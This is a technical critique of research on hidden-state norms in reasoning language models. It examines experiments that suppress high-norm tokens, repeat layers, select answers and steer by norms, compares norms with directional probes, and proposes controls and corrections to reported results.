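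With normalisation included, the gradient is at right angles to the final state, so a correction of length 1 makes a state of length 200 only 0.0025 longer. Training also changes the model's weights rather than the states themselves, so it doesn't directly produce even this small increase.

The explanation also fits badly with the entropy results. If long vectors helped the model commit to a token, large norms should go with low entropy, but Zhang and colleagues found that norm and entropy were positively correlated. They suggest that large norms can also mark tokens that were hard to learn, because the norm reflects the cumulative effect of past corrections. But the model computes each state afresh from its weights, and a correction could shorten a state as well as lengthen it. One could test this idea by tracking the same tokens through training and checking whether those with higher early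 loss end up with larger norms.

A weaker version of the argument could apply to states before the final one. Changing the direction of a state with a large norm takes a large update, which can increase the norm further. This would fit the last phase that Lombardo and colleagues describe. The norm would then rise because the model is settling on the next word, which it has to do for easy words as well as hard ones.

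### How late a prediction settles

Other researchers have tried to measure effort by how many layers a prediction needs. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, convert the state at every layer into a probability distribution over the next token and compare it with the final distribution. They use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions p and q are identical:

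JSD = H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q)

where H is entropy. A token settles at the first layer where the divergence is 0.5 or less. If that happens in the last 15% of the layers, they call it a deep-thinking token. In a model with 36 layers, this means layer 31 or later. The deep-thinking ratio is the share of such tokens in an answer.

Chen and colleagues tested eight model settings on AIME 2024, AIME 2025, another maths contest and GPQA, with 25 answers to each question. They sorted the answers into five groups by deep-thinking ratio and correlated it with accuracy across the groups. They did the same for length and for several measures of confidence:

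| Measure | Average correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Deep-thinking ratio | 0.687 |
| Self-certainty (distance from a uniform prediction) | 0.605 |
| Negative entropy | 0.571 |
| Average log probability | 0.527 |
| Number of tokens | −0.594 |

The correlation for the deep-thinking ratio was positive in 30 of the 32 combinations of model setting and benchmark, but it ranged from −0.657 to 0.976. Each correlation is calculated from five group averages, so it can be high even if the measure is a poor predictor for individual answers.

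Longer answers tended to be wrong more often, so the summed norm, which grows with length, would often be highest for failed attempts. That could be reasonable for a measure of computation, since a model may do a lot of computation on a problem it can't solve, but it is less reasonable for a measure of "reasoning intensity" that is supposed to help select good answers. Entropy raises the same problem, because higher entropy also tended to go with wrong answers (negative entropy has a correlation of 0.571), and Zhang and colleagues found that larger norms go with higher entropy.

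But it isn't clear that the deep-thinking ratio measures effort either. The ratio is higher where accuracy is high, but if hard problems required more effort, one might expect it to be higher where accuracy is low. An alternative explanation is that unsuccessful answers contain more filler. In the example that Chen and colleagues show, words such as "and" and "is" often settled early, while results after "+" or "=" settled late. A long answer with repeated self-checking could have a lower ratio because it contains more easy words, even if its hard steps took as many layers.

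This example also seems to conflict with the word clouds, in which connectives stand out. The conflict may be partly due to labelling. The state at "and" predicts the word after "and", whereas Chen and colleagues label each prediction by the word it produces. "And" could be easy to predict even when the word after it is hard to predict. A proper comparison would require calculating both measures for the same state.

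Another weakness of the method is that it applies the output matrix directly to earlier layers, which may hold the right information in a form that this matrix can't decode. Lombardo and colleagues found that their trained maps ranked the final token first at about 20% of positions from the first layer, while direct conversion recovered almost nothing until the last phase. A token that seems to settle late may therefore have been determined earlier but not yet converted to output form. Chen and colleagues' formula, as written, also doesn't normalise the state first. If their code doesn't either, longer vectors in late layers would give sharper distributions, and the settling layer would partly reflect norm growth.

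Hu and colleagues used a related definition, the layer at which the divergence from the final prediction drops below half its maximum. For Qwen2.5-14B, that layer came 0.85 of the way through the network on everyday language, 0.85 on grade-school maths and 0.90 on AIME. For Qwen2.5-32B, the figures were 0.95, 0.91 and 0.94, so predictions didn't consistently settle later on harder problems. The measure can also fail badly. For a 1.5B model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, it gave 0.07 on grade-school maths, compared with 0.75 on everyday language and 0.89 on AIME. Chen and colleagues' results are compatible with these averages, because predictions can settle at very different depths within an answer while the average stays about the same across tasks.

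That agrees with Csordás and colleagues, who found no deeper computation on harder maths problems or questions with more steps. These results weaken the assumption that a model puts more work into each token when the problem is harder, which underlies the use of the norm as a signal of reasoning effort. None of the tests measured whether the norm itself rises with difficulty.

A model can represent difficulty without doing more work. *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) describes probes that rank problems by difficulty from a model's states, with high correlations even when the training and test problems were in different languages. In Llama-3.1-8B, transfer between languages worked best at around layer 14 of 32, well before the last few layers, where Zhang and colleagues saw the norm rise in a Llama model of the same size. Unlike the norm, such a probe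 must be trained on problems of known difficulty. A state that encodes difficulty may also only describe the question, just as it might encode the question's language or topic.

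## Suppressing or reprocessing high-norm tokens

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a model's answers depend on its high-norm states, which correlations between the norm and signs of reasoning can't establish. Reducing the norms of those states lowered accuracy, and running a layer on them again mostly raised it. The researchers also used norms to choose among finished answers. Only the norm-reduction test had a random-token control, and the difference between high-norm and random tokens was large and consistent.

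### Shortening high-norm states

The experiment covers the last quarter of the layers. At each of these layers, the procedure compares the norm of every token's residual state with a threshold

τ = Q3 + k (Q3 − Q1)

where Q1 and Q3 are running estimates of the 25th and 75th percentiles of the norms at that layer, and k sets how unusual a norm has to be. The procedure multiplies every state above the threshold by 0.1, which keeps its direction and cuts its length to a tenth. In the control condition, it does the same to an equal proportion of randomly chosen tokens. Zhang and colleagues give results for 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 10% of tokens per layer, but not the value of k behind each percentage.

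They tested five Qwen3 models and the two Llama models trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, and state that each score is the mean of eight runs. With 1% of tokens suppressed, accuracy (in %) on two of the six benchmarks was:

| Model | GSM8K, unchanged | GSM8K, random | GSM8K, high-norm | BBH, unchanged | BBH, random | BBH, high-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 90.03 | 70.58 | 24.94 | 72.83 | 62.27 | 9.43 |
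| Qwen3-4B | 95.41 | 83.32 | 70.43 | 84.78 | 68.30 | 57.23 |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.91 | 89.52 | 83.78 | 84.67 | 75.17 | 51.84 |
| Qwen3-14B | 96.13 | 90.32 | 86.05 | 85.33 | 75.40 | 52.76 |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.44 | 96.06 | 92.77 | 85.79 | 85.16 | 78.65 |
| Llama 8B | 88.34 | 86.11 | 84.88 | 70.48 | 69.14 | 66.63 |
| Llama 70B | 94.31 | 92.31 | 86.32 | 84.81 | 76.36 | 58.64 |

The random suppression scores for Qwen3-32B are reordered here because the paper appears to have printed them in the wrong columns. The paper's row for 0.5% random suppression lists 85.39 for GSM8K and 96.44 for BBH, but the unchanged model scores 96.44 on GSM8K and 85.79 on BBH. All three random rows for this model make sense if their scores follow the alphabetical order of the benchmarks.

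With that correction, high-norm suppression did more damage than random suppression in every model, on every benchmark and at every percentage, apart from some ties at zero on AIME. The gap varied a lot. In Qwen3-1.7B, suppressing 0.5% of tokens lowered GSM8K accuracy to 48.67% when the tokens were high-norm and to 88.32% when they were random. In the Llama 8B model, the two conditions differed by only 1.2 points on GSM8K when 1% of tokens were suppressed.

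In their conference slides, Zhang and colleagues summarise the control as "Random → fine", but random suppression also did serious damage. Suppressing a random 5% of tokens lowered Qwen3-14B's score from 96.13% to 61.33% on GSM8K and from 58.79% to 5.58% on GPQA. GPQA has four options per question, so a model that reasoned badly but still chose an option should score about 25%. A score of 5.58% suggests that most outputs contained no usable answer. Suppressing 1% of high-norm tokens lowered the same model's GPQA score to 11.38%. These scores are low even though Zhang and colleagues used a more lenient rule for finding the answer in suppressed outputs.

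Zhang and colleagues also show two outputs for an easy word problem whose answer is $120. Suppressing 271 of 2,048 tokens at random made the model write broken words and stray Chinese characters, but it still reached the right answer. Suppressing 91 high-norm tokens made the text incoherent before the model had solved anything. They conclude that high-norm tokens are pivot points in the reasoning. But both outputs contain some of the same stray fragments, including "agra", "aValue" and the Chinese for "call me". These are unrelated to the problem, so the scaling may corrupt the next word in a similar way wherever it is applied.

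### What multiplying by 0.1 does

Blocks normalise the state before processing it, so the first block after the scaling produces the same write as before, but that write is now a much larger share of the sum. For example, if a state has length 100, a write of length 10 at right angles to it turns it by about 6 degrees. If the state is first shortened to length 10, the same write turns it by 45 degrees.

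The effect grows over the following layers. Ten such writes, all at right angles to the state and to one another, have a combined length of 31.6, which would turn the full-length state by 17.5 degrees and the shortened one by 72.5 degrees. In practice, the later writes would also change, because the blocks that produce them would receive inputs pointing in an unusual direction.

The intervention can also be described in another way. For a state h and a later write w,

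0.1h + w = 0.1 (h + 10w)

and the factor of 0.1 outside the brackets has no effect, because every later step normalises the state before reading it. Shortening a state to a tenth is therefore equivalent to making every later write to that token ten times as long.

"Suppression" is therefore a misleading name. The scaling weakens everything that earlier blocks wrote to the token and amplifies whatever the remaining blocks write, although Zhang and colleagues expected it to weaken intensive reasoning in the last quarter of the layers. Accuracy could fall because the model needs the earlier content, or because late writes are harmful at ten times their usual weight. The second possibility might explain the stray words, since writes that normally adjust a prediction slightly could begin to determine it.

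Scaling the state up instead of down would weaken the late blocks' effect on its direction. If a state of length 100 were multiplied by ten, a block output of length 10 would turn it by only about 0.6 degrees. If the late blocks matter most at high-norm tokens, this scaling should hurt accuracy more at those tokens than at random ones.

A write of a given length turns a longer state less, so the rotation alone doesn't explain why high-norm tokens are more sensitive. After scaling, a write of length 10 turns a state of length 100 by 45 degrees but a state of length 400 by only 14 degrees. The greater damage must have another cause. High-norm tokens may receive longer late writes, they may matter more to other tokens, or the model's predictions of what comes after them may be less certain.

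### Repeated scaling and the first token

The pseudocode applies the threshold separately at each layer, so it can scale the same token more than once. One scaling will usually bring an ordinary token below the threshold, but it may not be enough for a first token with massive activations. If that token's norm is 100 times that of other tokens, it is still ten times theirs after one scaling, so the next layer will probably scale it down again.

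Neither algorithm excludes the first token. Shi and colleagues found the usual very large, nearly constant vector there in Qwen3-4B, one of the models in this experiment. Scaling it once should do little immediate harm, because its direction stays the same and later blocks normalise it. After two scalings, however, its direction would be about as easy to change as that of an ordinary state, and it might stop working as an attention sink. That could disturb every later token that attends to it.

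Random suppression would rarely have this effect. At 1% per layer, the chance of scaling the first token at least once in ten layers is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

whereas the high-norm condition could scale it in every text. Part of the difference between the two conditions may therefore come from a single token that carries almost no information about the problem. Repeating the experiment without the first token, and without any delimiters that have massive activations, would show how large that part is.

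By the same calculation, randomly suppressing 1% of tokens at each of ten layers affects nearly 10% of tokens at least once. Suppressing high-norm tokens could affect a similar number, or it could scale the same few tokens repeatedly. The two conditions scale the same proportion of tokens at each layer, but they may differ in how many different tokens they affect and how strongly.

### Missing controls

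The experiment gives good evidence that high-norm tokens are more fragile than random ones under this change. The pattern holds across seven models and six benchmarks, and many of the differences are too large to be noise. It is less clear whether these tokens are more important to the reasoning, because the two groups differ in several other ways that could produce the same result.

One confound is the size of the change. Multiplying by 0.1 removes a vector of length 360 from a state of length 400, but only one of length 90 from a state of length 100. Making every change the same length would be simple, but it would turn the shorter states further. A better control would turn every selected state by the same angle, say 30 degrees in a random direction, and keep its norm unchanged. If changing high-norm tokens still did more damage, the size of the change could not be the reason.

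There is also no low-norm condition, so it is impossible to tell whether damage rises steadily with the norm or whether unusual states of any kind are fragile. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) includes a low-score condition, but for a different token score called NormLP. In Qwen3-4B, deleting high-scoring stretches of reasoning did 1.5% more damage than deleting random stretches on one maths benchmark and 1.1% more on another. Deleting low-scoring stretches did the least damage. The order was the same when the researchers kept the selected tokens but prevented later tokens from attending to them. The effects are small, but comparing all three conditions is more informative than comparing only high-scoring and random tokens.

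Token type is another possible explanation. Connectives are prominent among high-norm tokens in late layers, and some of them may matter whatever their norm. *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information* (2025) set the probability of certain "thinking tokens" to zero, so that the model could not write them. Accuracy on maths problems fell substantially, while blocking other tokens had little or no effect. This intervention removes words from the text instead of altering states, so it isn't directly comparable. But it shows, without reference to norms, that a group of words can be important.

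*Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) compares the effects of suppressing the 5% of prompt tokens that receive the most attention from the answer, the 5% that receive the least, and a fixed list of function words. This design could be adapted to norms. A norm experiment could also match every high-norm token with an ordinary-norm occurrence of the same word.

The matched tokens should also have similar output entropy. A small rotation can reverse the order of two next words with probabilities of 51% and 49%, but it probably won't if the probabilities are 99% and 1%. High-norm tokens tend to have higher entropy, so their predictions may be more fragile simply because the top candidates are closer in probability.

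Finally, the replacement value may exaggerate the damage. Zeroing the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B ruined the model, while setting them to their average did no measurable harm. Multiplying a state by 0.1, like zeroing it, produces a state that is unlikely to have occurred in training. Replacing each state with the average for the same word at the same layer, rescaled to the original norm, would remove context-specific information without making the norm unusually small.

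### Problems in the reported results

Zhang and colleagues are inconsistent about what they suppressed. In the main text and the pseudocode, they scale the whole hidden state of selected tokens, but part of the appendix refers to "hidden state dimensions with the largest ℓ2 norms". A single dimension has only a magnitude, and suppressing the dimensions with the largest magnitudes would test massive activations. The pseudocode and the counts in the worked example indicate that they scaled tokens.

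One baseline also looks wrong. In the suppression results, the unchanged Qwen3-4B scores 72.83% on AIME, but elsewhere the same model scores 60.00% on AIME 2024 and 56.66% on AIME 2025, an average of 58.33%. The 72.83 may be a copying error, since it matches the BBH score of Qwen3-1.7B in the same table. If 58.33% is right, suppressing 0.5% of tokens at random raised the score to 63.33%.

The AIME scores under suppression are probably not averages of eight runs. Nearly all are whole multiples of 1/60, which is what a single run on the two contests' 60 problems would produce. An average over eight runs would usually fall between those values, as the unchanged Qwen3-14B's score of 66.25% does. At a true accuracy of 30%, a single run has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so small differences on AIME are weak evidence. The main finding still stands because it also holds on much larger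 benchmarks.

### Running a layer again

If a high norm marks a token that needs a lot of computation, giving the model more computation there might help. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a method they call Adaptive Layer-wise Reasoning Recursion. When the norm of a state exceeds the threshold, usually with k = 1.5, the method feeds the output of the layer back into the same layer:

h(k+1) = Layer(h(k))

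Here k counts the passes. The method stops when another pass barely changes the state or when it reaches a limit on the number of passes. In the pseudocode, it also stops if the norm falls below the threshold, though this may be rare. When the researchers repeated layer 25 of Qwen3-1.7B, the norm grew quickly with each loop, and they estimated that four loops would probably push it above the largest norm otherwise seen in the model.

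Accuracy rose in 47 of 49 combinations of model and benchmark, compared with the same model without repetition. These are some of the results:

| Model | AIME 2024 | GSM8K | BBH | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 40.00 → 48.33 | 90.03 → 90.03 | 72.83 → 74.57 | 55.92 → 58.63 |
| Qwen3-4B | 60.00 → 70.00 | 95.41 → 95.53 | 84.78 → 87.39 | 67.92 → 71.66 |
| Qwen3-14B | 65.83 → 73.33 | 96.13 → 96.51 | 85.33 → 88.01 | 73.56 → 77.79 |
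| Llama 70B | 63.33 → 66.67 | 94.31 → 95.73 | 84.81 → 86.41 | 76.64 → 79.15 |

The gains on MMLU-Pro are the most reliable of these because the benchmark has thousands of questions and the reported standard deviation is below 0.5%. The headline averages, 4.51% over all benchmarks and 9.13% on hard ones, combine this method with answer selection and with steering by stored high-norm states. They are also relative gains, so an increase from 30.83% to 40.00% counts as almost 30% rather than 9.17 points.

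Zhang and colleagues don't report a test that repeats a layer at random tokens. Without one, the results can't show that high-norm tokens are the right places for repetition, because occasional repetition might help anywhere in the text. A comparison with low-norm or high-entropy tokens, using the same number of extra passes, would also be useful.

Their tests of different settings on Qwen3-4B raise further doubts:

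| Setting | AIME 2024 | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No repetition | 60.00 | 67.92 |
| k = 0.5 | 36.67 | 39.88 |
| k = 1.5 (default) | 70.00 | 71.66 |
| k = 3 | 70.83 | 72.73 |
| k = 6 | 69.17 | 71.41 |
| Fixed threshold | 23.33 | 69.59 |
| One loop | 66.67 | 70.42 |
| Eight loops | 36.67 | 46.55 |

If norms followed a bell curve, k = 1.5 would select about one token in 290, k = 3 about one in 850,000, and k = 6 practically none. Real norms have more extreme values, but k = 6 should still select far fewer tokens than k = 1.5. The gains are nearly the same, however. They may come from a few extreme outliers, in which case the first token and delimiters would again be the most likely candidates, or from some other difference between the two set-ups. Knowing how many tokens were repeated at each setting would help to decide between these explanations.

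Zhang and colleagues take the poor AIME result with a fixed threshold as evidence that the threshold must adapt to each text. But they set the fixed threshold at the average norm on MMLU-Pro, which could select far more tokens than the adaptive rule. The result may show only that repeating a layer too often is harmful, as the results for k = 0.5 also suggest.

It is also unclear whether the second pass does any new computation. A layer adds its write to the state, so running it twice gives approximately h + w₁ + w₂, where h is the original state and w₁ and w₂ are the two writes. If w₂ is similar to w₁, the effect is close to doubling the original write. Doubling a perpendicular write of length 10 would turn a state of length 100 by 11.3 degrees instead of 5.7. Doubling the write at the same tokens without running the layer again could test whether the second pass does anything more.

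This also makes the two interventions more similar than they seem. Shortening a state makes all later writes count ten times as much, while repeating a layer may make that one layer's write count two or three times as much. Shortening does harm and repeating seems to help, but this could be because shortening is a larger change, not because one method suppresses reasoning and the other supports it. The damage from eight loops fits this explanation.

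Repetition lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 28.80% to 25.18% on NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, and from 46.14% to 43.76% on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. Its score on a test of following instructions rose slightly, from 49.04% to 49.76%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the method makes the model overanalyse questions that it should answer from memory. If so, a high norm may show where a model can be made to reason more, but not whether it needs to.

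### Choosing among finished answers

Norm-based selection leaves the model's computation unchanged. The model answers each question several times, and the method picks the answer with the highest norm score. Selection was more accurate than the average of eight answers in 48 of 49 combinations of model and benchmark, and equally accurate in the other. For example, Qwen3-14B's accuracy rose from 85.33% to 88.95% on BBH, and Qwen3-32B's rose from 77.83% to 82.54% on MMLU-Pro.

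The average accuracy of eight answers is a weak baseline because it is the expected accuracy of picking one at random. Zhang and colleagues write that their method beats choosing the answer with the highest average log probability, but the accompanying results compare it only with the average. For two models, they also compare it with DeepConf, a method based on the model's confidence in its answers. The weighted version of DeepConf scored higher than their method on BBH, with 89.81% against 87.20% for Qwen3-4B and 80.65% against 74.14% for the Llama 8B model. On MMLU-Pro, it scored only 61.12% with Qwen3-4B, nearly 7 points below a random pick, so it may not have been working properly. They do not compare their method with a plain majority vote.

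Selection may favour longer answers, depending on which of the paper's three scores the researchers used. The sum of norms in the main text and the sum of peak heights in one appendix both tend to grow with length. The number of peaks per token, described as the default in another appendix, doesn't directly favour long answers.

With Qwen3-4B on AIME 2025, selecting answers by the plain sum scored 62.50%, by the number of peaks per token 60.00%, and by the raw number of peaks 57.50%, compared with 56.67% without selection. The sum's good result is surprising if it mainly picks long answers, because Chen and colleagues found that longer answers were more often wrong. Answers in this experiment were also limited to 16,384 tokens, and output cut off at that limit would have a high sum but often no final answer.

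Accuracy also depended on the choice of layers, which suggests that length doesn't explain the whole effect. An answer has the same number of tokens at every layer, but using only the middle layers gave 61.67% on AIME 2024 and 53.33% on AIME 2025, compared with 66.67% and 60.00% for the default. The late layers may therefore contain some information about answer quality beyond length, though the evidence is weak because each contest has only 30 problems.

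A better test would compare answers to the same problem. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* does this for a different score, using a regression that controls for answer length, average log probability and repeated phrases. The same analysis would show whether the norm score predicts correctness among answers of similar length.

Even that would not fully settle the question, because more careful reasoning may improve an answer partly by making it longer. Controlling for length would then remove some of the real effect. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses this problem for other features of model outputs and concludes that researchers need to change length directly. For norm-based selection, they could have the model write several answers within each of a few fixed token budgets and check whether the norm still picks out the correct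 ones.

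## Directional probes compared with norms

Choosing answers by norm requires no labelled examples, but it uses only the length of each state and ignores any information in its direction. A directional probe uses labelled examples to find a direction that separates states with some property, such as coming from a correct answer, from states without it. It then scores a new state by how far that state extends in this direction.

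### How to build a probe

The simplest probe is the difference between two averages. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) applies it to diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. With one vector h for each attempt at a problem, the direction is

v = mean(h | pass) − mean(h | fail)

and the score of a new attempt is v·h. In later experiments, the researchers first subtracted the average state of each problem, so that v couldn't succeed just by telling easy problems from hard ones. They also kept all attempts at one problem on the same side of the split between training and test data. (They chose the best layer by its test score, though, which flatters the result.)

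Finding a usable direction doesn't require many labels. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) computes one from fifty labelled examples. Its AUROC is 0.693, so a correct answer scores higher than an incorrect one about 69% of the time.

Logistic regression instead looks for the weights w and offset b that best predict the labels through

P(property) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

These weights can point in a very different direction from the difference of means. Suppose the first coordinate of a state is signal plus noise, and the second is the same noise. The signal is 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones, and the noise ranges from −10 to 10. If the noise is 7, a true statement has the state (8, 7) and a false one has (7, 7). On average the classes differ only in the first coordinate, so the difference of means is (1, 0). Projecting a state onto this direction gives its first coordinate,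 which barely separates the classes because the noise is so much larger than the signal. The weights (1, −1) cancel the noise and give exactly 1 for every true statement and 0 for every false one.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compared the weights of 150 probes, covering 25 tasks, three layers and two models, with their activation patterns. A probe's activation pattern is the covariance matrix of the states multiplied by the probe's weights. The median cosine between weights and pattern was only 0.30 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen2.5 7B. The pattern was almost identical to the difference of class means, with a median cosine of 0.99. For a probe fitted by least squares, this match follows exactly from the algebra. The low cosines matter in practice because the weights are good for detecting a property, but the difference of means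 better describes how the states differ.

### What a norm discards

If v has length 1, the reading v·h is the projection of h on v, or |h| cos θ. Take two states in a model with 4,096 dimensions:

| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Norm | 100 | 20 |
| Projection on v | 1 | 12 |
| Cosine with v | 0.01 | 0.6 |
| Projection after RMSNorm (gains of 1) | 0.64 | 38.4 |

A's norm is five times B's, but B's projection onto v is twelve times A's. RMSNorm rescales both states to a length of 64, which raises the projection ratio to sixty. The next block receives the normalised states, so the last row is the relevant one for anything there that responds to v.

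A's projection of 1 is also about what chance would produce. For a random direction in n dimensions, the average size of the projection is approximately

|h| √(2 / (πn))

which is about 1.2 for a norm of 100 and 4,096 dimensions. For B the same formula gives 0.25, so a projection of 12 is far outside the range of chance. Real states aren't random vectors, however. They share a large common component, which is one reason why probes need an offset or centred data. A first token with massive activations can also get a large reading from a small cosine. With a norm of 1,000 and a cosine of 0.05, its projection is 50, four times that of B.

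The norm of a state h discards its sign and direction. If a probe direction v separates true from false statements, readings of +12 and −12 indicate opposite answers, but h and −h have the same norm. A state with norm 100 can point anywhere in 4,096 dimensions, so the norm alone is not enough to tell which later blocks can use it. An attention head with 128 dimensions computes its query from at most 128 directions of the normalised state. The rest of the state can affect the query only by changing the number that normalisation divides by.

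Like a norm, a probe reduces the state to one number and discards much of the information in it. A state with a probe reading of zero may still be essential to some other part of the answer. Probes therefore suit questions about a named property. They are little help for finding the important tokens in a text without knowing what makes them important. A norm would be most useful for that task, if it worked.

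### Direction and magnitude on the same task

*Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (August 2026) provides one of the closer comparisons on reasoning. It trains a detector on one benchmark and tests it on others. A model processes a question together with each of several candidate answers, and the detector has to give the correct candidate the highest score. The initial detector is a "motion" reader, a small recurrent network that takes as input the displacement at every token and layer, which is the layer's full update, including its length. The researchers then added a direction reader, which takes as input h/|h| for the answer's tokens at six layers.

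When trained on ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions, the direction reader raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on all eight reasoning benchmarks. Accuracy rose from 61.5% to 64.5% on CommonsenseQA and from 61.3% to 81.7% on HellaSwag. States evidently still hold a lot of information about correctness when their length is removed. The full detector, which also includes a coarse code for the state's location, averaged 75.6% on four of the benchmarks with 5.1 million parameters. A much wider motion reader with 25.7 million parameters averaged 65.4%, so extra capacity doesn't explain the improvement from adding information about the state.

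The researchers also removed the length from the motion reader by scaling every displacement to length 1. The results depended heavily on the training benchmark:

| Training benchmark | Input | Reasoning accuracy | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Raw displacements | 64.9% | 46.7% |
| ARC-Challenge | Unit-length displacements | 53.7% | 36.6% |
| ARC-Easy | Raw displacements | 71.7% | 51.2% |
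| ARC-Easy | Unit-length displacements | 71.6% | 53.7% |

Removing the length lowered reasoning accuracy by about 11 points in one case. In the other, it caused no loss, and factual accuracy rose. Each figure comes from a single training run, so some of the difference may be due to chance. The 11-point drop also doesn't necessarily mean that longer displacements indicate better reasoning. Scaling every displacement separately gives a tiny one in an early layer the same weight as a large one near the end, so noise may obscure the useful ones. Dividing each displacement by the average length for its layer would avoid this and keep the differences between tokens.

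The study has no reader that receives only the norm, and the researchers acknowledge that some information about correctness may lie in the magnitude. They say that raw states scored lower than unit-length states during development, but give no figures. They also report that correct and incorrect answers differ in final-layer norm, in ways that depend on the dataset. This fits the 13-signal test by Torrielli and colleagues, in which a larger norm was sometimes associated with higher relevance and sometimes with lower.

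*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) trained linear probes for a range of concepts on raw states, on states scaled to length 1, and on the norm alone. The unit-length probes closely matched the raw ones, while the norm-only probes stayed close to chance for every dataset and model family. This held even for Gemma models, whose norms vary much more than those of Llama and Qwen, so large variation in norm is not evidence that the norm encodes the concept.

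The norm-only condition directly tests whether a state's norm encodes a concept. A linear probe on raw states can't compute the norm, because w·h changes sign when h does and |h| doesn't. If raw and unit-length probes perform equally well, this shows only that differences in length don't interfere with reading the direction. The norm-only result doesn't show whether the norm tracks reasoning effort or causal effect.

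Variation in activation norm sometimes makes directional probes less accurate. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) tracks the projection of a prompt's states onto a harmfulness direction from layer to layer. Scaling the states, as well as the direction, to length 1 raised the average F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, by 1.3 to 1.8 points. The researchers explain that raw projections mix meaning with magnitude, which varies between layers and with the length of the prompt. The gain is small, so the raw projections were already fairly good.

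A similar-looking result in *LLM Microscope* (2025) is less informative. Its classifiers predicted whether answers were correct almost as well from standardised states as from raw ones. But standardising subtracts a fixed mean from each coordinate and divides by a fixed spread, so it doesn't remove the norm. If one state is twice as long as another, most of that difference remains. A classifier that begins with a linear map can also undo the scaling by adjusting its weights, so one would expect near-identical performance anyway.

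### Limits of a learned direction

Outperforming the norm is easy, and simple probes often fail harder tests. In the reasoning-error study, a linear probe trained on HellaSwag chose the right answer on 86.4% of HellaSwag questions but on only 27.1% of MMLU questions, where guessing gives about 25%. The same probe scored 85.4% on Story Cloze, where the task is to choose between two endings for a short story, so it may have learned what makes a continuation plausible rather than what makes an answer correct. Probes trained on other datasets transferred better, but all lost accuracy on some benchmarks.

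The model's own probabilities can also be more accurate than a probe. The same study scored each candidate by the average log probability of its tokens, which requires no labels. Across the eight reasoning benchmarks, this method was right 55.1% of the time, below the linear probes' average of 59.5%. But on FACTOR-news, where each wrong option changes one fact in a correct passage, it was right 72.3% of the time, compared with an average of 31.2% for the probes and 58.2% for the full three-part detector.

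Choosing the shortest answer, without running a model, gives 88.8% on TriviaQA and 95.9% on HaluEval in the versions the researchers considered, so they excluded both datasets. Almost any score looks good on such data, and a summed norm would be especially easy to misread because it grows with the number of tokens.

*Confidence Without Cause* (2026) tests a probe that predicts whether a model's answers to physics questions are sensitive to shortcuts. The probe clearly beat simple text features and a judgement by another language model. But a combination of signals that don't require activations, such as the model's uncertainty, reached an AUROC of 0.705. Adding the hidden states raised it to 0.772, though the interval for the gain ran from −0.001 to 0.137, so there may be no real gain. A probe for correctness also reached 0.766, which the researchers relate to the overlap between shortcut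 sensitivity and difficulty. A probe may therefore succeed by detecting something broader than the property it was trained to predict.

### Steering with high-norm states

The best case for norms against learned directions comes from steering. Zhang and colleagues keep a cache of earlier states with unusually high norms while the model writes its answer. When a new state h has a high norm too, they find the cached state h* with the highest cosine to it and add a multiple:

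h′ = h + λh*

They compared this with steering by SAE features, which requires a trained autoencoder. The accuracies (in %) were:

| Benchmark | Qwen3-4B, unchanged | Qwen3-4B, high-norm states | Qwen3-4B, SAE | Llama 8B, unchanged | Llama 8B, high-norm states | Llama 8B, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 60.00 | 66.67 | 65.00 | 40.00 | 51.67 | 53.33 |
| AIME 2025 | 56.66 | 60.83 | 58.33 | 33.33 | 40.00 | 38.33 |
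| BBH | 84.78 | 87.18 | 87.51 | 70.48 | 70.90 | 70.94 |
| GPQA | 50.22 | 51.33 | 50.73 | 50.45 | 55.13 | 54.20 |
| GSM8K | 95.41 | 96.68 | 96.45 | 88.34 | 90.40 | 90.87 |
| GSM-Plus | 78.90 | 79.76 | 80.15 | 67.95 | 66.43 | 65.88 |
| MMLU-Pro | 67.92 | 71.15 | 70.64 | 59.27 | 60.67 | 59.57 |

High-norm states did better in nine of the fourteen comparisons and SAE features in five. On AIME 2024 the two methods differ by 1.67 points, or half a problem out of 30, and each wins once. Zhang and colleagues report only that the standard deviation on AIME is below 5%, so differences this small could easily be noise. Only the 1.1-point advantage on MMLU-Pro for the Llama model clearly exceeds the upper limit they give for the standard deviation on that benchmark. The two methods therefore perform about equally, which is still a practical success for the norm because it needs no autoencoder. Steering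 by entropy or by log probability scored lower than high-norm steering in 27 of 28 comparisons.

The intervention depends on direction as well as norm. The norm determines when to intervene and which states enter the cache, and the cosine then determines which cached states to add. For example, suppose h and h* both have length 200, their cosine similarity is 0.8, and λ is 0.1. The added vector λh* has length 20, with a component of 16 along h and 12 perpendicular to it. The new state is about 8% longer than h and points 3.2 degrees away from it. Either change could be responsible for the gain in accuracy.

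Two extra conditions would separate the effect of the change in direction from that of the added length. Scaling h′ back to a length of 200 would keep only the change in direction, and multiplying h by 1.08 would keep only the added length. A third condition could add cached states with ordinary norms, chosen by the same cosine rule. If those worked just as well, adding a similar earlier state would be enough, and the norm would have no special role.

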